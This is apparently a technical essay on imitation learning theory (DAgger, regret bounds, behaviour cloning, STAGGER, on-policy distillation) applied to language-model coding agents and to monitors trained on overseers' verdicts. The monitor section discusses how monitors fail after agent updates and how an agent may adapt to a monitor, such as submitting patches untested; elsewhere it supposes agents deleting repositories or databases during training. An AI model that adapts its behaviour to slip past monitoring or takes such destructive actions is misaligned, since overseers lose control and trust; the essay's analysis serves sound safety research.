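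*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) shows that the last agent can be the worst, even though it has trained on the most data and most practitioners would rather deploy it. In the paper's two-step example, the policy is a single number x, used as the action at both steps. The first action moves the system from state 0 to state 10x. The expert's action always equals the current state, and the cost is the squared difference between the state 10x and the second action x, or 81x², so the policy x = 0 is perfect. Follow-the-Leader starts here from x = 1 and then sets x to the average of the states seen so far.

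| Round | Policy x | State reached (10x) | Cost (81x²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 81 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 8,100 |
| 3 | 55 | 550 | 245,025 |
| 4 | 220 | 2,200 | 3,920,400 |

Each round fits the policy to states that the next policy will overshoot. The theorem still holds because no single x matches the expert on 10, 100, 550 and 2,200 at once, so ε_N grows too. Even the perfect policy, x = 0, has high error by this measure, because it is wrong in every state that the earlier policies reached. A large ε_N can therefore mean either that the class contains no good policy or that its good policies do poorly on states they would never visit. A coding agent that always finds the right module might be unable to rescue a project after 50 steps of work on the wrong one. Its error rate on an earlier agent's histories would then be high, and ε_N includes those histories for as long as training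 continues.

If the multiplier in the example is below 1 instead of 10, the sequence settles at x = 0. Cheng and Boots generalise this multiplier to a stability constant θ, which measures how strongly a change in the policy affects the training signal by changing the states visited, relative to the curvature of the loss. When θ is below 1, the excess error of the last policy shrinks like N^(2θ − 2), and when θ is above 1 it may grow. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) restates the result for θ below 1 in terms of dynamic regret, which compares each policy with the best one for that round's states. In that case, DAgger's average dynamic regret goes to zero. Long software tasks may well have a θ above 1, because one different step early on can change the whole history that follows.

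Cheng and Boots analyse two remedies. The first has the overseer act with a fixed probability q at each step, and their condition for stability is q^T > 1 − 1/θ. For a task of T = 100 steps with θ = 2, q must exceed 0.993, so the overseer would do nearly the whole task. The second gives the overseer's original demonstrations a fixed extra weight in training, so that later rounds don't dilute them. With enough weight, the last policy becomes reliable and the leftover error grows only by a constant factor. This needs no further labels, and a developer who wants to deploy the last policy has good reason to do it.

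### Low disagreement and harm

An agent can also reach a low error rate by ruining the task. Ross and Bagnell describe a learner that drives near a cliff. If it goes straight over the edge, the expert's choice at every later step is to keep going straight, which is easy to imitate. Similarly, if a coding agent deletes the repository at step 1, the reviewer's only sensible choice for the other 99 steps is to report the failure. If the agent does the same, it has disagreed with the reviewer once in 100 steps. The theorem accounts for this through u, which is about 100 here, but the training loss counts the deletion and a badly chosen search command equally. Labels that record the cost of each action can distinguish the two errors.

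The guarantee also doesn't limit what happens during training. In DAgger, the overseer labels a state after the run has passed through it, which is too late to stop a destructive command. If β_i drops to 0 after the first round, an agent trained on a handful of demonstrations does whole tasks alone in round 2. A single disastrous round adds at most ℓ_max/N to the average loss, or 0.1% of ℓ_max when N = 1,000, so regret can be low even if the agent deletes a database in round 3. A developer training a coding agent this way has to run the early rounds in a copy of the system or have someone check actions before they take effect.

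### Neural networks

The proof needs a no-regret method, and Follow-the-Leader is one when the loss is strongly convex. But a neural network's loss isn't convex in the network's weights, and training may stop well short of the best fit. Logarithmic loss is convex in the network's output probabilities, but those depend on the weights in a complicated way, so the loss still isn't convex in the weights.

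Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, prove that imperfect training is not the only obstacle to low regret. They consider learners that choose one policy per round from a fixed class, possibly at random, and incur a loss for each disagreement with the expert. For any such learner, there is a task on which regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, N. In their construction, every policy in the class leads to states where it is almost always wrong. The learner's average loss is at least (T − 1)/T, or 0.99 for a 100-step task, while one fixed policy would have had an average loss of at most 0.5 on the same states. Average regret therefore never approaches zero, however many rounds are run.

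Their solution is to draw a policy at random at each step of a task. The expected loss is then a weighted sum of the individual policies' losses, which makes it convex in the weights, and standard methods achieve regret of order √N. For a coding agent, this would mean switching at random between several trained versions within one task. Drawing one version at random for the whole task doesn't have this effect.

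Lavington, Vaswani and Schmidt (2022), in *Improved Policy Optimization for Online Imitation Learning*, prove that Follow-the-Leader's total regret stays below a constant, even when the loss isn't convex in the weights. They assume that the policy class contains the expert's policy, that each round of training finds the exact best fit, and that the loss meets a mild condition. Large networks may come close to satisfying the first two assumptions. But this is the realisable case, where behaviour cloning also reaches zero error with unlimited data. When the class doesn't contain the expert's policy, Lavington and colleagues show that the regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In their grid-world example, the expert's labels are noisy and the learner keeps switching between two answers.

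For a language-model agent that can't fully reproduce its overseer, the theorem establishes at best that if the average regret is small, some agent in the sequence is nearly as good as ε_N allows. A developer can partly estimate this regret from the logs by comparing each agent's disagreement with the overseer in its own round to the training error of a single model fitted afterwards to all rounds. That training error only approximates ε_N from above, since another model may fit better.

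### Training a monitor on verdicts

The same procedure can train a monitor, with the overseer's verdicts as labels. In each round, the current monitor supervises some tasks, the overseer gives a verdict on every step the agent proposed, and the developer retrains the monitor on all verdicts so far. If the agent stays fixed, it counts as part of the environment and the whole theorem applies. Recoverability u is then the most that one wrong verdict can add to the total cost if the overseer gives all later verdicts.

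The agent rarely stays fixed in practice. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a deployed system can drift through changes to its prompts, model, tools, user feedback and refusal rules. Unlike a held-out test, a regret bound doesn't assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. Even if the agent changes between rounds 300 and 301, the average error of the monitors is still ε_N + γ_N. The bound uTε applies to each round separately, so the average extra cost of relying on these monitors instead of the overseer is at most uT(ε_N + γ_N), where u is its largest value in any round.

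The average is also the right quantity to bound for a monitor, because every monitor in the sequence was in service for a time and its errors mattered. Nobody needs to pick out the best one, and doing so would be of little use, since it achieved its low error rate with an agent that may no longer exist. But errors can be high in a particular round even when the average is low, and they are likely to be highest just after an update.

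The best fixed monitor may also be poor. Suppose the monitor's only input is the proposed command. The old agent used a delete command to clear temporary files, and the new agent uses the same command on customers' files. If such commands make up 10% of steps and each agent was in use for half of the rounds, any fixed monitor is wrong on at least 5% of steps. Its regret can be zero even though the bound on extra cost is 10 when T = 100 and u = 2. Adding the file path to the monitor's input would help more than any number of further rounds.

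A stricter goal is low dynamic regret, which requires doing nearly as well as the best monitor for each round. Li and Zhang show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee this in their setting, even when the environment is fixed. Developers can still give recent data more weight. With plain data aggregation, after 900 rounds with one agent and 100 with its successor, nine-tenths of the labels describe the old agent.

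Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, tested this kind of weighting on monitors that predict when a robot arm will fail. Their labels are the outcomes of runs instead of an overseer's verdicts. After every run, they refit the monitor's last layer to all past outcomes, gradually giving older ones less weight. They replayed 434 recorded runs with unannounced switches of task and policy version. After a switch, the refitted monitor scored a failing run above a successful one 65.6% of the time, compared with 53.6% for a frozen monitor and 50% for chance. A monitor restarted from scratch at the switch reached 61.3%, which suggests that old data remained useful. In simulation, refitting improved the ranking on four of five test suites. Even so, a monitor that misranks about a third of pairs of failing and successful runs after a switch can't replace an overseer.

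Jadhav and colleagues also adjust the alarm threshold after each successful run. This keeps the long-run share of false alarms within about 2 percentage points of the 10% target after 1,000 successes, regardless of the scores. They point out that the bound doesn't measure detection, so a monitor with random scores would satisfy it. Error rates on verdicts can also hide poor detection. If the reviewer would block one step in 1,000, a monitor that allows everything has an error rate of 0.1%. Counting each missed danger 100 times as heavily makes the loss reflect how bad such a monitor is, but it also multiplies ℓ_max by 100, so the sampling bound requires 10,000 times as many runs for the same precision.

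A further problem arises when the agent reacts to the monitor. Suppose a monitor blocks most test runs, and the agent learns to submit its patches untested. Any monitor would struggle to judge those patches, so this one has low regret, even though a monitor that allowed the tests would never have had to judge them. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning here, because it scores each alternative on situations that the actual choices produced. In their extreme example, one particular first move makes every later loss 1 whatever the player does. A player who makes that move has zero regret, although a different first move would have kept every loss at zero.

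Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which compares the player's loss with what a fixed alternative would have lost, given how the opponent would have reacted to that alternative. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses the same measure for opponents that adapt to the learner's recent policies. No method can keep average policy regret low against every opponent with unlimited memory. If the opponent's reactions depend only on the last few rounds, Arora and colleagues show that the player can keep it low by holding each choice fixed for a batch of rounds, so that the reactions settle before the next update. Ordinary regret of order √N then becomes policy regret of order N^(2/3). Over 1,000 rounds, the average per round rises from about 0.03 to 0.1, ignoring constants. This favours updating a monitor occasionally rather than continuously. Batching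 offers no protection if the agent keeps notes between tasks or trains on its past refusals, since one early verdict can then affect its behaviour indefinitely.

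## When correcting the agent's own runs beats demonstrating

Labelling an agent's own runs is more work than recording demonstrations. The classic reason to do it anyway is that the bound for behaviour cloning grows with T², while that for data aggregation grows with uT. Foster and colleagues weakened that argument in 2024. They proved that the bound for behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss has no explicit factor of T if the overseer always takes the same action in a given state, the policy class Π contains the overseer's policy, and the agent uses the same parameters at every step.

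Let n be the number of demonstrated runs, |Π| the number of policies in the class, and R the largest total cost that a task can have. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π̂) − J(π*) ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

The term ln|Π| grows with the number of candidate policies the data must rule out. Neural networks have infinitely many possible settings, so other measures of complexity replace it. Task length can otherwise affect the bound only through R. If every step can incur a penalty of 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly with T. If the task is scored only pass or fail, R = 1, and a long task needs no more demonstrations than a short one unless it also needs a larger policy class.

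### Errors per run

The older proof counts disagreements step by step. Foster and colleagues instead use ρ, the probability that the agent and the overseer disagree at least once in a run. An error rate of 1% on 100-step tasks can mean ρ = 1%, if all the errors fall in one run out of 100, or ρ = 100%, if every run contains one error. The agent's run is identical to the overseer's until they first disagree, so on average the agent does at most Rρ worse than the overseer.

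ρ also has the same value whether it is measured on the overseer's demonstrations or on the agent's own runs. A run without any disagreement is equally likely whichever of them is in charge, because both would take the same actions. The error rate ε can differ between the two.

A simple case shows why n demonstrations make ρ small. Suppose every policy in the class takes one definite action in each state. A policy that disagrees with the reviewer in a fraction ρ of runs matches all n demonstrations with probability (1 − ρ)^n, which is at most e^(−ρn). With |Π| candidates, the chance that any policy with ρ above ln(|Π|/δ)/n matches them all is at most δ. The bound doesn't depend on T because each run counts as a single test, however many steps it has. Foster and colleagues extend the result to policies that assign probabilities to actions. The log losses along a run sum to the negative log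 of the probability the agent gives the reviewer's whole sequence of actions, so minimising the total fits entire runs.

With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the coding agent's ρ is at most 1.7% in the simple case. The extra cost is then at most 1.7 on a 100-step task with R = 100. If the developer used the same data only to bound the error rate per step, they would get ε ≤ 1.7% and an extra-cost bound of T²ε = 168, which exceeds the task's maximum possible cost.

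This is consistent with the quadratic lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues. Their learner may need a separate rule for every step, which multiplies ln|Π| by T. With R = T, that makes the new bound quadratic too. Foster and colleagues show that an interactive learner can replace R with u in that setting, so interaction still has an advantage. Language models use the same weights at every step, which puts them closer to the case where interaction has no advantage.

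Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction with imitators that had the same network architecture as the expert. Longer tasks didn't noticeably widen the gap between imitator and expert on Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, or on the Atari game BeamRider, but they did on a task of closing brackets in the right order. Measurements of the expert network's weights suggested that longer bracket strings required a more complex expert, which corresponds to a larger ln|Π|. Long software projects may well resemble the bracket task, since a reviewer uses more kinds of judgement over a week's work than over an hour's.

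### What interaction cannot improve

Under the same assumptions, interaction has no general advantage if supervision is counted per run. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which every method, interactive or offline, has an expected extra cost of order T/n. This holds even though u = 1 and the learner knows how the environment works.

Something similar could happen with the coding agent. Suppose one task in 1,000 uses an old programming language, and every step of that task requires the same choice between two answers. After 1,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that no such task has come up. If the agent then guesses wrong, it makes a mistake at each of 100 steps in one task out of 1,000, which averages 0.1 mistakes per task, or T/n. Labelling the agent's own runs doesn't help because the agent's behaviour doesn't affect which tasks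 arrive.

If the reviewer sometimes takes different actions in the same state, the gap between the agent's performance and the reviewer's shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n. Interaction can't improve this rate in general either.

### Counting labels instead of runs

Li and Zhang (2025), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, reply that human effort shouldn't be measured in runs. In the lower-bound example, the state never changes during a run, so labelling all 100 steps teaches the agent no more than labelling one. A reviewer of the agent's runs can label one step in each and spread the effort over many tasks. This is harder for a demonstrator, who has to do the first 59 steps before showing what to do at step 60.

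Their algorithm, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger with one label per round. The agent does a task, the reviewer labels one randomly chosen step, and the learner updates before the next task. After N labels, the final policy picks one of the N agents at random for each new task. If the overseer always takes the same action in a given state and the class contains the overseer's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

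J(π̂) − J(π*) ≤ uT × (ln|Π| + 2 ln(1/δ)) / N

The learner starts by giving every policy in the class a weight of 1/|Π|. After each label, it multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that policy gave the label, then rescales the weights. At each step, the agent follows the weighted mixture. Because the overseer's own policy gives every label a probability of 1, the mixture gives the whole sequence of N labels a probability of at least 1/|Π|. Its total logarithmic loss is therefore at most ln|Π|, however large N is. Logarithmic loss is never smaller than the chance of disagreement, so the average error rate on the agents' own states is at most ln|Π|/N in expectation. Substituting this for ε in uTε gives the main term of the bound.

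To compare the methods at equal cost, let one demonstrated step cost 1 and one label on the agent's runs cost C. The price of N labels would buy CN demonstrated steps, or CN/T runs. Behaviour cloning on those runs has a bound of about RT ln|Π|/(CN), while STAGGER's is about uT ln|Π|/N. STAGGER has the better guarantee when

C < R/u

For R = 100 and u = 2, the threshold is 50. If the reviewer takes one minute to demonstrate a step, labelling the agent's run has the better guarantee as long as each step takes less than 50 minutes to label.

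The table shows the bounds, without constants or confidence terms, for a million candidate policies, T = 100 and a budget of 10,000 demonstrated steps.

| Type of task | Behaviour cloning | STAGGER, C = 1 | STAGGER, C = 5 | Break-even C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step can cost 1, mistakes are cheap to repair (R = 100, u = 2) | 13.8 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 50 |
| Every step can cost 1, one mistake can ruin the task (R = 100, u = 100) | 13.8 | 13.8 | 69 | 1 |
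| Pass or fail, one mistake adds at most 10 points to the failure probability (R = 1, u = 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.014 | 0.07 | 10 |
| Pass or fail, one mistake can ensure failure (R = 1, u = 1) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 1 |

A label on the agent's run should take at least as much effort as a demonstrated step, so a break-even value of 1 means interaction has no advantage in these bounds. Coding tasks scored by a final test suite could easily be in the last row. The comparison also uses upper bounds, and Li and Zhang leave open how few labels the best possible method would need in general.

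Reading time can cancel much of the advantage. To label one random step of a 100-step history, the reviewer has to understand about 50 earlier steps on average. If reading a step takes a quarter as long as doing it, C is about 13. With R = 100 and u = 2, STAGGER keeps the better guarantee as long as reading a step is faster than doing it.

Labelling several steps after reading a history once would reduce the effort per label. But the later labels tend to add less information, and the learner can't update between them. Li and Zhang say that waiting for a whole run's labels can increase the number of labels needed by a factor of T. Their analysis also ignores the resources the agent's runs use, which is unrealistic for a coding agent that would have to complete 10,000 tasks to collect 10,000 labels.

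The experiments used four robots simulated in MuJoCo, with tasks of 1,000 steps and a trained neural network as the overseer. When labels and demonstrated steps cost the same, STAGGER learned more reliably than behaviour cloning. On several tasks it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though the gain was smaller on the four-legged Ant and the one-legged Hopper. For the two-legged Walker, the paper suggests that interaction would still be worthwhile at C = 3. These savings are well short of a factor of 50. The robots' actions are also continuous, while the theorem covers discrete ones.

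### Combining demonstrations with corrections

Most developers will already have some demonstrations. Li and Zhang's WARM-STAGGER uses them to discard every policy that contradicts a demonstration, then runs STAGGER on the rest. Its guarantee is roughly the better of those for demonstrations alone and STAGGER alone, although the complexity term for the demonstrations can be up to T times larger.

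Combining demonstrations with corrections can also do much better than either method alone. In the paper's example, an expert drives along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action is fatal. Now and then the car drifts onto a safe slope, where a wrong action takes it to a rest area that the expert never visits. Demonstrations never show how to leave the rest area, so a driver trained only on them has to learn the right action in nearly every state on the slope to avoid getting stuck in the rest area. A driver that learns only from corrections keeps falling off the cliff before it has seen much of the edge. WARM-STAGGER, which uses both, learns the edge from demonstrations, reaches the rest area on its own and needs only a few expert labels to learn the way out.

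For the coding agent, demonstrations could teach the normal workflow and the commands it must never get wrong. Corrections could then teach it to abandon a mistaken diagnosis, something a competent reviewer's own records rarely show. In the MuJoCo tests, Li and Zhang gave an eighth, a quarter or half of the label budget to demonstrations. When each correction used twice as much of the budget as a demonstrated step, a suitable split did better than either source alone across the four robots. The best split varied, so a developer would have to find it by trial.

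### When the agent cannot match the overseer

All of these guarantees assume realisability. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that when this assumption fails (the misspecified case), the task length T matters again, even with unlimited demonstrations. They compare the agent's and overseer's distributions over whole runs using the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The approximation factor is the learned policy's distance from the overseer divided by that of the best policy in the class. For behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss, this factor can grow in proportion to T.

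Suppose a developer has to choose between two coding agents for 100-step tasks. Agent A copies the reviewer perfectly in 99.9% of runs, but in the other 0.1% it gives each of the reviewer's actions a probability of only 0.01. Agent B gives the reviewer's action a probability of 0.996 at every step of every run. A's average logarithmic loss per run is 0.001 × 100 × ln 100 = 0.46, while B's is 100 × 0.004 = 0.40. Behaviour cloning therefore selects B, even though B departs from the reviewer in 33% of runs and A does so in only about 0.1%. A's loss is higher because each of its rare bad runs adds a large loss at all 100 steps.

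The effect on performance can be large. If the best available policy has a squared distance of 0.001, its failure probability is at most about 3 percentage points above the overseer's. Multiplying the squared distance by 100 raises that limit to 32 points, ignoring constants.

Interaction doesn't automatically remove this factor. Rohatgi and colleagues show that for any learner that fixes its policy one step at a time, using the overseer's policy up to that step and its own earlier choices, there is a task with an approximation factor of order T. This includes Forward, an early interactive method that trains a separate policy for each step on the states its earlier policies reach. But in their construction the best policy's squared distance is only 2^(−T), so even 100 times that is negligible when T = 100. They leave open whether other interactive methods can avoid the factor. An offline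 method can avoid it in principle by comparing policies on whole runs, but the computation is impractical for large policy classes.

Interaction can help under misspecification because an agent may be able to do the task well, but not in the overseer's way. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, prove that demonstrations can then be very inefficient, even for a task with a single step. Suppose the overseer fixes 99% of bugs with a clever shortcut that a small agent can't learn, and the rest with a slow method that it can. Only one demonstration in 100 shows the agent something useful, so it may need about 100 times as many. If the overseer scores the agent's own attempts instead, the agent can find the slow method, provided the scores favour it.

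Zhang and colleagues also tested language models on an arithmetic puzzle and on maths problems. To guarantee realisability, they trained a model by reinforcement learning and used it to oversee the original model, the student. Fine-tuning the student on the overseer's answers was enough to match the overseer, and scoring the student's own answers didn't improve accuracy or speed any further. When the demonstrations came from a source that the student couldn't fully imitate, fine-tuning fell well short. These tasks involve writing one answer without using tools or changing files, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. Researchers have since tried data aggregation on coding agents.

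A strong overseer does not always help a limited agent. In another of their experiments, two 7-billion-parameter models each scored the outputs of the same smaller student. One raised the student's average on competition maths problems from 25.0% to 32.8%, and the other only to 27.1%. Zhang and colleagues' theorem requires the overseer's preferences to track success among the policies the student can learn. If a reviewer scores patches partly on style, and the agent can improve its style only by fixing fewer bugs, labels on its own runs will push it towards fixing fewer bugs.

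The agent may also not need to copy the overseer's full policy. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) give an interactive algorithm, OVI, that succeeds if the learner can represent the overseer's value function, meaning the expected score of each action if the overseer acts from then on. This is easier when many actions are equally good, since the learner doesn't have to predict which one the overseer would choose. They prove that demonstrations alone aren't enough under the same assumption. In control tasks, OVI beat both behaviour cloning and DAgger, with the largest gains when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. However, the number of labels needed for the guarantee grows with T⁵, so the theorem shows that learning is possible but doesn't give a realistic estimate of how many labels it takes.

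### Overseers who know more than the agent

Misspecification can also come from what only the overseer knows, such as the cause of last month's outage. Suppose restarting a certain server caused it. Among histories that look the same to the agent, half involve that fragile server, so the overseer waits, and in the other half the overseer restarts the server. The best the agent can do as an imitator is to restart half the time, whichever server it is.

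More labels of the same kind won't change this. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the lowest achievable logarithmic loss equals the conditional mutual information between the overseer's action and the private information, given what the learner sees. In the server example, this minimum is ln 2, or about 0.69, per decision, even with a perfect learning algorithm and unlimited data.

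In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) bound the harm from hidden facts by how well the agent can infer them from its history. Their decodability error at each step is one minus the probability of the most likely hidden state given the agent's history, averaged over histories. For tasks scored between 0 and 1, some policy using only the agent's information has an expected score at most twice the sum of these errors below the overseer's. If the agent infers the hidden state with 99.9% confidence at each of 100 steps, the shortfall is at most 0.2. In simulated walking tasks, they found that imitating a better-informed expert did worse relative to ordinary reinforcement learning as they added random noise to the motors. An agent working on a system that other people keep changing could have a similar problem, because old observations tell it less about the current state.

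*Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a further problem in image models. It studied students that see a full image and learn from a teacher that sees an enlarged crop of the relevant part. The teacher labels the student's own outputs, so the training is already interactive. The base model used its zoom tool on every question. Four students trained from it by published methods used the tool on 7% to 59% of questions, and they agreed with false claims about images 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the base model did. The teacher had no need to zoom, so its labels taught the students to answer confidently without zooming in.

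The coding agent could learn the same habit from a reviewer who never checks the incident log because they remember its contents. One remedy is to put the log in the agent's input. Another is for the reviewer to label the step that would be right for someone with only the agent's information, such as searching the log before a restart. Dai and colleagues took a similar approach by rewarding the student for zooming in on the region the teacher had seen. That student zoomed on 87% of questions and scored 5.5 points higher on average than one trained by plain imitation.

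### Deciding whether to pay for the labels

Before collecting any corrections, a developer can check whether the loss on held-out demonstrations keeps falling towards zero as the data grow. If it does, the agent can probably match the reviewer, and more demonstrations may be enough. The developer can test this by estimating the error rate on the agent's own states, which takes roughly eight hours of labelling. If that rate is already low enough for uTε to be acceptable, a larger programme of corrections would add little.

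If the loss levels off well above zero, the developer should find out why by asking a second qualified person what they would do in a sample of states, given only the agent's input. If this person can't reproduce the reviewer's choices, the reviewer may be using private information, which the developer should add to the agent's input before buying more labels. The reviewer may also be inconsistent or wrong, in which case corrections will contain the same errors. If the second person agrees with the reviewer and the agent still can't learn the choices, the agent is probably too limited to copy them. Labels on the agent's own runs then help most, provided that the reviewer rewards solutions the agent can carry out.

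The remaining condition is that C is below its break-even value, which depends on u. The developer can estimate C by timing the reviewer on a few dozen labels, then have the reviewer take over after some of the agent's mistakes and measure the loss from each one. The average loss will understate u, which is a maximum, so the developer also has to list the actions whose damage nobody could repair. If the agent can take any of them, u may be as large as R, and corrections lose their advantage in the bounds even at C = 1. Blocking those actions during training could raise the break-even C in the coding example from 1 back to 50.

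## Data aggregation tested on language-model agents

Since late 2025, researchers have tested forms of data aggregation on language-model agents that fix bugs, answer questions with a search tool, or do chores in text-based simulated houses. The overseer in these tests is another language model, usually a larger one.

### Drift in coding agents

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* has the clearest measurement of drift. It compares two coding agents, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, with their overseer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both agents had already learned from Claude's work by behaviour cloning. Each model produced 50 runs on the same ten bug-fixing tasks. An embedding model then converted the history at every turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that similar histories got similar lists.

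The researchers fitted bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to groups of ten lists and computed the Fréchet distance between the agent's groups and the overseer's. For a single number with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, this distance is

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

The distance is zero only if the two distributions have the same centre and spread, and the version for long lists works the same way. It fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept climbing. Groups of the overseer's own runs stayed close to one another throughout.

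The theory predicts this pattern, but some of the gap may be harmless. An agent that words its reasoning differently from Claude adds more of its own text at every turn, which moves the embedding even if all its actions are sound. Ten histories are also very few for estimating the spread of 4,096 numbers.

Li and colleagues came closer to measuring disagreement. They let a 4-billion-parameter agent work on 100 tasks and compared its token probabilities with the overseer's in the states it reached. During behaviour cloning, the divergence per token fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. For agents trained on a mixture of their own and the overseer's turns, it stayed near 0.10. Even 0.10 per token adds up to 10 over a 100-token turn, which is too large to put a useful limit on the error rate ε.

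### Letting the overseer finish the run

In on-policy expert corrections, the agent works alone until a randomly chosen turn between 0 and 30, and then the overseer takes over and finishes the task. In one run, the agent spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it. The overseer then found it, wrote a patch and tested it. The developer keeps only runs that pass the unit tests and trains the agent only on the overseer's turns, keeping the agent's own turns as context.

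These runs follow the handover policies π_{1:t} from the proof of the uTε bound, so they also roughly show how recoverable the agent's mistakes are. On training tasks, the 32-billion-parameter agent passed the tests in 36% of runs on its own and in 62.3% when Claude took over partway. In some of the remaining failures, the agent may have made mistakes that Claude couldn't undo, but Claude might also have failed some of those tasks even if it had done them from the start.

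The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests for each fix. The larger agent solved 31.2% of them before further training. It solved 36.0% after training on 3,000 more demonstrations, and 40.0%, or 20 more issues, when trained instead on 2,000 demonstrations and 961 corrected runs. The smaller agent's relative gain over behaviour cloning was similar, at 14%.

Two details of the training data mattered nearly as much as the corrections. When the larger agent also trained on its own turns from the corrected runs, it solved only 31.8% of tasks. The developer also filtered out runs that repeated the same action three times in a row or used at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. These runs made up only 3.6% of the data and had all passed their tests, but keeping them lowered the score from 40.0% to 36.4%. Passing tests is therefore weak evidence that a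 run's steps are worth copying.

The no-regret theorem isn't known to cover this method. Only the overseer's first action after the takeover responds to a state that the agent reached alone, because the overseer's own actions help produce every later state. In a smaller comparison, the timing of the takeover made little difference. Agents solved 31.0% of tasks with takeovers at turns 0–6 and 32.6% with takeovers at turns 16–30.

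### Mixing control turn by turn

Li and colleagues stayed closer to the original DAgger procedure. At each turn, they chose at random whether the agent or the overseer acted, and the overseer provided a label every time. Their agents were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the overseer was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model. Training took five rounds of 512 tasks each. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each agent then solved alone, excluding 34 tasks whose software would not build.

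| Training method | 4B agent | 8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behaviour cloning on the overseer's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Overseer finishes the run (AggreVaTe-style) | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-level mixing (DAgger-style) | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn-level mixing beat on-policy distillation, the strongest existing method, by 3.9 points (18 tasks) for the smaller agent and 3.6 points (17 tasks) for the larger. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of tasks alone, so neither margin would be convincing by itself. But both agents improved, and both also did slightly better on 100 tasks held out from the training collection.

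The AggreVaTe-style variant is named after a method in Ross and Bagnell's 2014 paper. The agent acts for a random number of turns, up to 40, and then the overseer completes the run. On-policy expert corrections use the same handover, but here the agent also trains on the overseer's labels for the turns before the takeover. The original AggreVaTe uses handovers to measure the loss that follows an action if the expert acts from then on. Li and colleagues borrow only the handover and still train on the overseer's choice of action. The variant beat on-policy distillation by 1.1 points at both sizes but scored 2.5 to 2.8 points below turn-level mixing. It may have fallen short because the states long after a takeover look much like those in ordinary demonstrations.

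While the DAgger-style agents were training, the overseer took every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in each of the last three. At 60%, the agent takes all the turns in a given stretch of five only 1% of the time. The training histories therefore contain many isolated mistakes and very few long excursions, such as 20 steps spent rewriting the wrong module. The regret theorem gives no useful bound here, because its penalty for mixing stays at the maximum in every round. Each round also trained the agent on a new batch of labels instead of all the labels so far, so the procedure was no longer Follow-the-Leader.

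This help seems to have been useful, especially early in training. After about 3,000 training samples, the 4B agent trained with turn-level mixing solved 20% of a 100-task subset, compared with 13% for on-policy distillation, where the agent acts alone from the start.

### Grading the agent's own words

On-policy distillation is a close relative of DAgger, and Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* credits DAgger as an inspiration. The agent writes its own answer, and the overseer grades each token (a word or part of a word). If π(x) and π*(x) are the probabilities that the agent and the overseer give to token x, the grade is

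ln π*(x) − ln π(x)

Training makes tokens with high grades more likely. In DAgger the overseer supplies the label, whereas here the agent supplies the token and the overseer only scores it. The two methods also minimise different versions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions:

- Forward KL, as in DAgger with logarithmic loss: the sum over actions of π*(a) ln[π*(a)/π(a)]
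- Reverse KL, as in on-policy distillation: the sum over actions of π(a) ln[π(a)/π*(a)]

Suppose that in some state the overseer searches the code with probability 0.5, runs the tests with probability 0.499 and deletes a file with probability 0.001. Agent A always searches. Agent B searches or runs the tests with probability 0.4 each and deletes the file with probability 0.2. Forward KL is infinite for A, because A never runs the tests, and 0.22 for B. Reverse KL is 0.69 for A and 0.88 for B, so by that measure the agent that never deletes the file is closer to the overseer. An overseer who cares more about avoiding bad actions than about copying every good one might prefer reverse KL. But it requires the overseer's probability for each token, which a human reviewer can't provide, while DAgger needs only an action.

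*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) separated the choice of divergence from the choice of which model writes the history. The study trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on maths problems under larger overseers. When training covered 4,096 tokens per answer, using the smaller model's histories instead of the overseer's raised average accuracy by 3.55 points. The gain averaged 1.80 points across this setting and a 128-token one, which implies almost no gain at 128 tokens. This fits the theory, since errors have less room to compound over fewer tokens.

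Reverse KL gave accuracy 2.45 points higher than forward KL on average, but it left little variety in the model's answers. In one comparison, further reinforcement learning lowered the reverse-KL model's accuracy from about 45% to 36% and raised the forward-KL model's from about 40% to 45%. The better method can therefore depend on whether more training will follow.

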